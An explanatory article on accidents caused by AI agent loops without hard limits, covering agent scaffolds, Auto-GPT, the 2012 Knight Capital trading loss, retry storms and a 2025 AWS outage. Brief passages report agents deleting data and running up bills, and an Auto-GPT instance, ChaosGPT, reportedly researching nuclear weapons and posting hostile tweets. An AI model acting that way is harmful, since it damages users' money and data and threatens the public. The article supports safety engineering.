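# Accidents caused by simple AI agent loops without coherent goals

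## Agent loops and what it means to have no coherent goal

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Most current agents combine a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold sends text to the model, carries out any action requested in the model's output, and sends back the result. Each request is called a tool call, and it can be as small as listing the files in a folder or as large as renting a server.

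Agents of this design have run up large bills, repeated actions that should have happened once, and deleted data that people needed. The loop caused the damage because each result led to another action and nothing stopped the run in time. Trading systems and web services failed in similar ways before language models existed. Much writing on AI risk concerns a different danger, a capable system that consistently pursues a wrong goal.

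### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

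With two limits added, a bare version of the program looks like this:

```
1  history = [instructions, task]
2  steps, spent = 0, 0
3  while steps < MAX_STEPS and spent < MAX_SPEND:   # hard limit
4      reply = call_model(history)
5      history.append(reply)
6      if reply.tool_call is None: return reply     # model-dependent exit
7      result = execute(reply.tool_call)
8      history.append(result)
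9      steps, spent = steps + 1, spent + reply.cost + result.cost
```

Line 4 gives the model the whole history. Line 5 adds the reply to that history, and line 8 adds the result. These two additions form the feedback path, through which the output of one step becomes input to a later one.

The program has two exits. Line 6 ends the run only if the model produces a reply without a tool call. Line 3 sets a hard limit, which the scaffold checks before each action. Once the limit is reached, the scaffold stops the run regardless of what the model produces. An e-mail warning that spending has passed $100 is only an alert, because it does not stop the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same distinction to define an infinite agentic loop, a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model or tool calls without an effective stopping bound. An exit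 that depends on the model's output does not count as such a bound, and neither does a limit outside the repeating part of the program.

A programmer can write `while True` in line 3 and delete the counters, and usually nobody will notice. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes an ordinary run in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass, Claude, Anthropic's model, requests the test command, which reports three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth reply contains only text, and the loop ends. A cap of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit, which is probably one reason people set loose limits or none.

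Even a well-placed limit has small gaps. Anthropic's kit compares spending with the cap only after a reply arrives, because the price of a reply depends on its length. The total can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. The kit also counts only the cost of text the model processes, so its total would not include server rent. A command that never finishes keeps the program at line 7, so the check in line 3 cannot run. Codex's shell tool accepts a timeout with each command, which can prevent this.

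The history grows on every pass, and the scaffold sends all of it each time. Suppose each pass adds 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Pass *n* then sends about 1,000 × *n* tokens, and a run of *N* passes sends about 1,000 × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 in total, or about 5 million tokens for 100 passes and 20 million for 200. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically, and explains that caching keeps the model's computation closer to linear by reusing earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

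When the history approaches the most text a model can take in at once (its context window), both Codex and Anthropic's kit replace it with a shorter version. This is called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. Compaction could therefore remove a spending limit that appears only in the opening prompt, but it cannot change line 3.

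### Thin scaffolds

A scaffold is thin when it does little more than call the model repeatedly, with few or no limits, checks or separate records of progress. The best-known early example is Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user entered a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program repeatedly prompted the model for the next action. A writer for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital spent an afternoon with the code and found that it had a straightforward core, made up of an initial prompt, a set of actions, a message history and a workspace for files.

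Auto-GPT had one strong check by default, which was that a person had to authorise its commands. The early instructions in AutoGPT's *Auto GPT* have the user type "y" to authorise a single command, "y -N" to authorise the next N, or "n" to quit. Continuous mode removed the need for authorisation. The user guide from AutoGPT (the project later dropped the hyphen) advises against the mode and warns that it "may cause your AI to run forever". The program has an option that caps the number of steps, but the user must remember to add it. Otherwise, the user has to press Control and C to stop the program.

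Users soon found the program stuck repeating subtasks it had already attempted, and developers blamed its poor memory of earlier steps. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens at the time, according to TechTarget. At that rate, a stuck loop sending 6,000 tokens twice a minute would cost about $260 over twelve hours, excluding output charges.

*On AutoGPT*, a blog post from the first weeks after the release, cited a user's remark that someone had to watch the program for loops, and called the problem "easy enough to fix". The fix takes only one line of code, line 3, but it is also easy to leave out. A reader commenting on the post was less optimistic, and expected agent disasters to happen to people who left out safeguards such as tracking the money spent and stopping at a set sum.

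The plain loop remains common. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and classed 42 of them (60%) as agent loops. Wei argues that in this design the model's output alone determines whether the agent retries, skips or replans after a failure, and that no rule limits the number of attempts. Wei lists AutoGPT among the systems without bounded recovery. AutoGPT has an optional cap on total steps, but that cap sets no separate limit on how many steps can go to one failing action. The 60% is best treated as a rough figure because a single author classified the projects, in a position paper that proposes a rival design.

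Current agent products put many more controls around the loop. Anthropic's kit offers caps on passes and spending, permission rules for each tool, and "hooks", functions that run before a tool call and can block it. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections they can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover external tools that users connect. The caps in Anthropic's kit are optional, and without them the loop "runs until Claude finishes on its own". Anthropic considers that fine for well-scoped tasks but recommends a budget for agents in production. Popular agent frameworks also have step limits, which developers can disable or put in the wrong place. How thin an agent's loop is therefore depends at least as much on how somebody has set it up as on which product they chose.

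### Three senses of "goal"

Auto-GPT had a field for goals, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command called `/goal`. In both products, a goal is an instruction written in a prompt. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that the user of `/goal` writes a condition, such as a web page reaching a performance score of 90, and a maximum number of tries. Whenever the model is about to finish, a second model checks the condition and, if it hasn't been met, sends the first model back to work. The persistence therefore comes from the scaffold. If the condition is impossible to meet, the loop stops only when it reaches the maximum number of tries.

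An agent's instructions can also poorly predict what it will do. In 2023 a user set up an Auto-GPT instance called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

People also use "goal" for the local aim of finishing the current step. When a scaffold refuses a tool call, the refusal goes into the history as the result of the call. Anthropic reports that Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent that tries another command after a permission error has a goal in this everyday sense, but the goal may not extend beyond that step. An observer can't tell from the episode what the agent will do with the next task.

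A coherent goal is an aim that explains and predicts a system's choices across many different situations, including how it responds to obstacles. If a system has the coherent goal of obtaining and keeping a certain dataset, one would expect it to look for a second source if the first closed, check that the file was complete, and protect the copy if someone tried to delete it. Any one of these behaviours alone is weak evidence of the goal. The goal becomes a useful explanation when it predicts behaviour in situations other than those it was inferred from.

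Behaviour can be persistent and harmful without anything of that kind. Two lines of code are enough:

```
while not download(url):
    log("failed, trying again")
```

Suppose the owner of the file has moved it. The script sends a request, gets an error, writes a line to its log and sends the request again. At 20 requests a second, that makes 1.7 million a day. The traffic can slow the server for everyone else, and the log can fill the disk of the machine running the script. The loop may continue for months. The script never looks in another folder, even if the file is only one folder away. If someone puts an empty file at the old address, the script ends, although nobody has the data. If an administrator deletes the script, it does nothing to prevent this. A reader can predict all of this from the two lines, but would get several of the cases wrong by assuming that the script "wants the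 file".

When a language model replaces the script, it is harder to tell whether the agent has a goal. The agent may read the error message, search for another copy, or try a password that it finds in a folder. Varied attempts look far more like the pursuit of a goal than identical ones do, and "it is trying to get the file" may be the best description anyone has of the agent's behaviour during the task. A single accident cannot establish whether the agent would pursue the same aim in other tasks. Even if the accident can be explained without a coherent goal, the model may still have had one, and some researchers argue that capable agents will come to have them.

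### Four kinds of accident

The simplest way for an unlimited loop to go wrong is a runaway retry. An action fails, line 8 adds the error to the history, line 4 calls the model again, and the reply requests the same action. How much this matters depends on the action. Listing the files in a folder is idempotent, meaning that doing it a thousand times has the same effect as doing it once. Renting a server is not idempotent, so an agent that misses the confirmation of its first rental may end up with five servers. Wei adds that a language model can produce different output from the same input, so a retry may do something new instead of repeating the old action.

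An agent loop without a spending cap can keep spending money even when nothing has failed. Anthropic gives "improve this codebase" as an example of an open-ended prompt, and there is nearly always something left to improve. Each pass may be sensible on its own, but the bill grows because nobody set a limit based on what the whole job was worth.

In a cascade of tool calls, one action sets off several others. Anthropic advises users to try a large job on a small part of the work first, because one of its workflow features can start hundreds of agents. If a lead agent starts ten helpers and each makes twenty tool calls, one request has caused 200 tool calls, an amplification factor of 200. If helpers can start more helpers, the factor multiplies at every level. A step limit on the lead agent does little to prevent this. The limit has to cover the lead agent and all the helpers below it, as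 the spending cap in Anthropic's kit does by counting the helpers' costs towards the total.

Self-amplifying errors arise because the history holds tool outputs and the model's own statements side by side, and a thin scaffold doesn't mark which of them anyone has checked. If the model misreads an error message as proof that a password has expired, that conclusion goes into the history at line 5, and the next reply starts from it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns of such compounding errors and advises that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, for instance by running the code they have written. A hard limit helps least with this kind of accident, because the agent may have acted on the mistake before the limit ends the run.

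Real cases mix the four categories. Retries cost money, a misread message can start the retries, and helper agents multiply both. Classifying an accident usually means judging which part did the most harm.

A thin scaffold can still run a strong model. Anthropic describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and recommends that developers start by calling the model directly, since many designs take only a few lines of code. Anyone with an account can run the strongest model on sale inside `while True`. A stronger model will finish more of its tasks and so reach line 6 more often, which makes an endless run less likely. But its owner also has more reason to give it long jobs, passwords and a payment card, even though line 3 is still missing.

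## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading loop that lost its stop condition

A loop can cause this kind of damage even without a language model. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in Jersey City, spent about 45 minutes trading shares to fill customer orders it had already filled. Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million.

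The best public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It covers the history of the faulty code, the events of the morning and the rules that Knight broke. Knight accepted the order, which closed the case in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the counter went missing

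An order to buy 1,000 shares often has to go to market in pieces. Knight's router, SMARS, took the customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges, depending on how many shares were on offer. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the parent order was full. The SEC describes this logic in words, and a simplified version in code would be:

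```
filled = 0
while filled < parent.quantity:
    send(child_order)
    filled = filled + shares_just_traded
```

With child orders of 100 shares, this loop ends after ten trades. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code, to use it in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. In the sketch, this amounts to deleting the last line, so `filled` stays at zero and the loop never ends. The change did no harm for seven years because no order reached the code.

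In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote software to take part. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the software in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work. From then on, a "yes" in the flag started the new software on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

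When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

According to the SEC's order, 212 parent orders led to over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The amplification factor was therefore about 19,000 executions, or 1.9 million shares, per parent order. The average execution was for about 100 shares, and the average pace was nearly 1,500 executions a second. The amplification factor is less certain when counted in child orders, because one child order can produce several executions or none. The SEC's order mentions only "millions" of child orders, while a press release from the SEC (2013) gives more than 4 million,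 possibly because orders were confused with executions.

By the end, Knight had an unintended net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Its trading had also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Much of the loss appears to have come from buying shares at inflated prices and selling them back for less, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012).

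The $440 million in Popper's headline was Knight's first estimate. The firm raised it to $461.1 million in October, and Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives a realised pre-tax loss of about $457.6 million. That is slightly below the SEC's figure of "over $460 million". Even the first estimate exceeded the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million. Knight survived on $400 million from a group of investors, who received stock convertible into 73% of the company.

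Power Peg had only one of the two exits in the agent loop described earlier. Its counter ended the run when the job was done, as a reply without a tool call does for an agent, but it had no hard limit like the one in line 3. The loop also did not depend on errors. Knight's trades were going through, and each one made the position larger, whereas in a computer network, failed requests can generate the retries that keep an outage going.

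### Ninety-seven e-mails and a repair that spread the fault

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for the early trading session caused an internal system to send e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

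The wording probably made the warning easier to miss. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier, so a reader could easily have taken a message that it was disabled to mean that everything was normal.

The SEC argues that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the accident. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique from the field of web operations, objects to such reasoning. It argues that a regulator's order compares a firm's conduct with the rules but does not explain why the conduct made sense to people at the time. It adds that warning signs precede every outage and stand out once everyone knows which ones mattered. It also asks whether the SEC's paragraph about the e-mails would read differently if there had been one e-mail, or 10,000. The objection is fair because the order leaves out how many other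 automated messages the same people received that morning. The e-mails show that the firm had the information, but they are weaker evidence that anyone was careless in missing it.

After trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that officials on the exchange floor also warned Knight that it was the source of the unusual trades. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the router went on trading while the technology team looked for the fault.

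In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new software, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight were now running it.

The team restored the last working version, a normal response to trouble after an installation, as Kitchen Soap points out. The new software was the obvious suspect, and Knight was still publicly blaming it the next day. But the old version had worked in July only because no orders carrying the flag had reached it, and now such orders were arriving.

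This kind of repair depends on a correct diagnosis. Disconnecting the router, SMARS, from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but it would also have halted a system that alone carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to weigh a certain interruption for customers against a loss of unknown size.

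### The limit that was missing

Knight had many controls, but most of them checked orders before they entered the router, SMARS. Checking the 212 parent orders could not have helped, because they were legitimate and the multiplication happened inside SMARS. The firm had no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those entering it. Knight did limit how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the limit did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the opening and were bound for the opening auction.

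The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades, sent no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits, so staff watching it had to remember them. In heavy trading it also lagged and gave inaccurate reports. Knight's final positions add up to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that average pace, the account passed its limit in under a second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to enforce it.

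What the firm lacked was a hard limit on its total exposure. Let *E* be the value of everything the firm holds plus all the orders it has sent that have not yet traded, let *v* be the value of the next order, and let *L* be the most the firm is willing to risk. The program sends the order only if

*E* + *v* ≤ *L*

and otherwise rejects it. The check has to come before each order, and it has to cover the whole firm, because a run of small orders can look harmless one at a time. A child order for 100 shares is among the most ordinary things on a stock exchange.

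Outstanding orders belong in *E* because reports of completed trades arrive late. Suppose *L* is $10 million and a faulty program sends 1,000 orders of $20,000 each before the first report comes back. A check that counts only completed trades would show zero exposure, although the firm has already committed itself to $20 million. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not count outstanding orders.

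US law already required such a limit. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set capital threshold for the whole firm, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. One commenter on the draft rule had asked for the limit to count only completed trades. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, requires automated checks before each trade, based on orders sent. It lets firms discount orders that are unlikely to trade, provided they keep testing the model used to calculate the discount.

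The same document describes a hypothetical accident in which a malfunctioning algorithm repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 each, 1,000 times a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, Knight's router ran at a similar speed for 45 minutes. The complaint about hindsight is much weaker here than for the e-mails, because the regulator had described this type of failure in advance and Knight had been subject to the rule since July 2011.

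Knight had reviewed its controls before that date and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not look more broadly at whether its systems could send erroneous orders. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to build a hard stop. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

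A position limit would have reduced the loss without preventing the fault. Knight lost about 7 cents for every dollar of its final positions. If a firm-wide limit of $100 million had stopped the router, the trading would have lasted about 40 seconds at the average pace, and the loss would have been about $7 million at the same ratio. This is a rough estimate, and a firm of Knight's size might have needed a higher limit for its normal business.

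Stopping one firm's trading can also harm others. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews with people in the industry and on fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that automated markets are so fast and closely linked that people have little time to intervene, but they also found that safeguards within individual firms can make a market less stable. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, many trading programs halted automatically because their data looked unreliable, and prices fell further as traders withdrew. Min and Borch still favour strong controls within firms, combined with market-wide measures. For a firm in Knight's position, a limit is hard to argue against, since its router was itself distorting prices. Examiners from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, still find missing or unreasonable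 pre-trade limits, according to its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

### A large loss without a goal

It is hard to find a goal that fits what Power Peg did. It was not making money, and the customers' orders had already been filled. "Trade as much as possible" describes the eighth server that morning, but the same code had sat there for years without trading until a flagged order started it.

When engineers tried to stop the trading, it spread to seven more machines. The flag fully explains this, and anyone who had read the code and knew which version each server held could have predicted it. An observer who saw the same thing in a more sophisticated system could take it for resistance to being shut down.

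The case therefore shows that a simple system can cause a large accident. Knight's loss depended on how fast the router could trade, how much of the firm's money it could commit, and how long it ran before somebody stopped it.

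## Retry storms: how recovery code keeps an outage going

Unlike the runaway at Knight, one in a web service can start with failed requests. Programs that call each other over a network usually retry after an error, because many errors are brief and the second attempt works. But when the error comes from overload, each retry adds to the load. If thousands of callers retry at once, they create a retry storm, which can keep the service down for hours after engineers have fixed the original problem.

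Computer scientists call this kind of outage a metastable failure. Bronson and colleagues described the class in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), with simplified examples from Facebook. Such a failure begins with a service that copes with its normal load but has little spare capacity. A trigger, such as a faulty update or a burst of visitors, briefly overloads the service. The overload starts a feedback loop, called a sustaining effect, which creates enough extra work to keep the service overloaded after the trigger has gone.

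Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

### Twenty-two outages

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies to see how often such failures happen outside Facebook (*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, 2022). They looked for a temporary trigger, signs that work had multiplied, and repairs that involved cutting the load. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations.

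Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect, occurring in more than half of the incidents according to the paper. Its text names 11 of these, and its table of the 21 public cases lists retries for one more. In other cases the extra work came from growing queues or detailed logging of failed requests. At Twitter it came from garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory, which slowed the service more as requests piled up.

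The share may be somewhat high, because the researchers searched for extra load from retries as one of the signs of a metastable failure. They also had to use their judgement when reports were short, and marked several cases as only plausible. Metastable failures are a small fraction of all incidents, since the researchers found 21 in hundreds of reports, but they tend to be serious. At least four of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were metastable failures, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

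### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a caller makes at most *r* retries. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability *p*, and the third only if both fail, which has probability *p*². The expected number of attempts per request is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*r*

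If every attempt fails, this comes to *r* + 1. For a service that receives 700 new requests a second, with three retries allowed, the load looks like this:

| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts per request | Load per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 700 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 778 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1,313 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 2,407 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 2,800 |

Programmers like retries because, at low failure rates, they add few requests and hide most errors from users. Real failures tend to cluster, which adds more requests. If the same 10% of requests fail every time and the limit is four attempts, the average is 1.3 attempts per request.

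Suppose the service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and a fault stops it completely for a few seconds. All four attempts at each request fail, and the load rises to 2,800 requests a second. When the fault clears, the service's capacity returns, but it is receiving nearly three times as many requests as it can handle.

The service would still recover from this load if it completed 1,000 useful requests every second and could reject the rest without using any capacity, because only 700 new requests arrive each second and each needs to succeed only once. It stays down if the overload also prevents useful work. Suppose callers wait one second for an answer before retrying, and the service takes requests in order of arrival. The queue grows by 1,800 requests a second, so it contains more than 1,000 after about 0.6 seconds. Every new request then waits longer than a second, and the service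 finishes it after the caller has stopped waiting. Although the service is running at full speed, the failure rate stays at 100% and the load stays at 2,800 requests a second.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large services, gives an example of the same condition. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The 100 that fail are retried a second later, on top of the next 10,100, and the excess keeps growing. The overload may continue even after new requests fall to 9,000 a second, if the server spends much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway.

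Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect on a real database, MongoDB, with three copies of the data on separate machines. A client sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. They then cut the main machine's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600, and the database had not recovered when the run ended at 500 seconds. It did recover when they shortened the cut to nine seconds, reduced it from 80% to 78%, or kept the full cut but lowered normal demand by about 30%. An operator could hardly have told from the first few seconds which runs would recover.

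Huang and colleagues also derive a level of demand that is safe whatever the trigger. If retries are the only source of extra work, that level is the normal capacity divided by the maximum number of attempts per request, which in the example is 1,000 / 4 = 250 requests a second. Below 250, the service will always recover once the trigger has gone, because even four attempts for every request fit within its capacity. At 700 it is vulnerable, and whether it recovers depends on the size and length of the trigger. Cutting the limit to one retry raises the safe level to 500, but if retries are unlimited, no level of demand is safe.

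A partial failure can also trigger a retry storm. In a conference talk by Huang and colleagues, a service with the same normal capacity and demand can temporarily handle only 600 requests a second. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

Retries multiply further in large services, which consist of layers that call each other. In Google's example, a web page calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. If the three layers above the database each make up to four attempts, one click by a user can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example with five layers and three attempts at each, which makes 243. Each team may have chosen a modest number without knowing what the other layers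 do. Both companies advise against retrying at several levels, and Amazon usually retries at a single point for operations that use few resources.

### AWS, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted many services. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a race between two automated processes broke an address record, which engineers repaired after about two and a half hours. A backlog then kept new servers from starting for another three hours.

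The race involved DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updates its DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner keeps producing new plans, which list the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one.

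That night one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates. Meanwhile another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. Just then the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and, because its check was out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now live, and left the address record empty. The deletion also blocked all Enactors from making further updates, so people had to repair the record by hand.

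The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored it by 2:25 a.m. This part of the accident involved only one faulty record, and the fault did not multiply. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40, as old copies of the record expired.

The backlog arose in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Its management system holds a "lease" on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases slowly expired, and a machine without a valid lease cannot take new virtual servers. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected.

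When DynamoDB returned, the management system began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued more to replace them. AWS says the system had entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress. The empty record was the trigger, and the repeated lease attempts were the sustaining effect, much like the queue in the worked example, where the service spent all its time on requests that had already expired.

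AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers restricted incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines in the management system, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had leases on every physical machine, and launches began to succeed again.

The system that distributes network settings to new servers also had a backlog, which it cleared by 10:36 a.m. AWS describes no feedback there, so this backlog may have been only postponed work. Some new servers entered service before their settings arrived, and they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. This overloaded the checking system and caused it to remove working capacity from service. Engineers turned off these automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair, although part of that time came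 from limits that engineers imposed and then lifted gradually.

AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to test the lease recovery process and to better limit incoming work when queues are long. The race condition had to be fixed, but any other long interruption to DynamoDB could have caused the same mass expiry of leases.

### Remedies and their limits

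The usual first remedy is exponential backoff, where the caller waits longer after each failure, such as one second, then two, then four. Programmers add a random delay, called jitter, so that callers that failed together do not all retry at once. This works well for a short burst because it moves some requests to a time when the load is lower.

Backoff helps much less in a long overload. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that it often postpones work without reducing it. In the worked example, 700 new requests arrive every second whether or not earlier callers are waiting. Once the delays have passed, each second still brings 700 first attempts and 2,100 retries, or 2,800 attempts in all. Brooker finds that backoff helps when there are few callers and each finishes one request before starting the next, because waiting then delays the caller's future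 requests too.

A retry budget limits the total directly. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on practice at Google, describes a limit of three attempts per request and a rule that a caller may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. The three-attempt limit alone lets traffic nearly triple, but adding the 10% rule holds it to about 1.1 times its normal level. In the example, that is about 770 requests a second, well within the capacity of 1,000.

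Another version gives each caller a "token bucket". Each success adds a fraction of a token and each retry uses a whole one, so callers can make fewer retries when fewer requests succeed. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker found in a simulation that this method was much less effective when the same traffic came from 1,000 callers instead of 10, because each small caller started with a full bucket and made too few requests to empty it. Minimum allowances can cause a similar problem. By default, Twitter's networking library allows retries for 20% of requests plus at least ten retries a second, as Oliver describes in *Retry Budgets* (2016). With 100 callers, those minimums could add up to 1,000 retries a second, the full capacity of the service in the example.

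A circuit breaker stops calls to a service once failures pass a threshold, so the caller fails immediately without using the network. This protects the service, but Brooker argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that it can turn a partial failure into a complete one. For example, a database might store customers on three machines by surname. If only the machine for A to H is overloaded, tripping the breaker also cuts off customers named Smith, while not tripping it gives the overloaded machine no relief. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, breakers are also difficult to test and can lengthen recovery, and Amazon limits retries with token buckets instead.

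In load shedding, the service quickly rejects some requests so that it can finish the others. This works even if callers don't limit their own requests, but rejecting requests also takes work. At 2,800 requests a second, the service in the example would exhaust its capacity if rejecting a request took just over a third as much work as answering it. Google's systems therefore also have callers hold back some requests.

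Operators also have to decide how much load to shed. To be certain of recovery in the example, they would have to cut demand from 700 to 250, turning away nearly two-thirds of users. During the Twitter incident, operators reduced the load in several steps to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level, yet the success rate kept falling. It recovered only after they restarted the service.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to this kind of outage. This requires assuming how callers will respond to failure, which is easy for a program that retries three times but much harder for a language model.

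### When the caller can rephrase

Several of these remedies depend on knowing which requests are retries. Google's callers attach a count of previous attempts to each request. High counts on many requests indicate that the overload is widespread, so the server can return an error that signals callers to stop retrying. For actions that should happen only once, Amazon's callers attach a label to the request, and the server does not repeat the action if a second request has the same label.

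Conventional retry code sends the same request again, so it can keep the retry counter and the request's label. In an agent loop, the model may instead respond to an error with a narrower search, a different command, or the same question in other words. The software that sends requests over the network treats this as a new request, so it restarts the counter at zero, allows the full number of retries again, and changes any automatic label it adds. The label matters most when the action creates something, such as a server.

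Suppose a model tries six wordings of a failing query and the network software makes four attempts at each, so that one task causes 24 attempts. A 10% retry budget would still allow about 6.6 attempts per task, because each rewording counts as a new request and the budget permits retries worth another 10%. The budget's designer expected 1.1. If all 700 requests a second in the example came from such agents, the load would reach about 4,600 a second.

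Rewording a request can be the right response to an error. A request with a misspelled file name will fail until somebody changes it, and a model that reads an "overloaded" message may stop or use another service. A single agent also makes one request at a time and takes several seconds to produce each reply, which resembles the case where Brooker found backoff effective. The danger is greater when many agents depend on the same service, or when one agent starts many helpers. Cockroach Labs argues that such parallel work makes the source of a surge harder to identify. The company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells databases for heavy loads, but its reasoning is sound.

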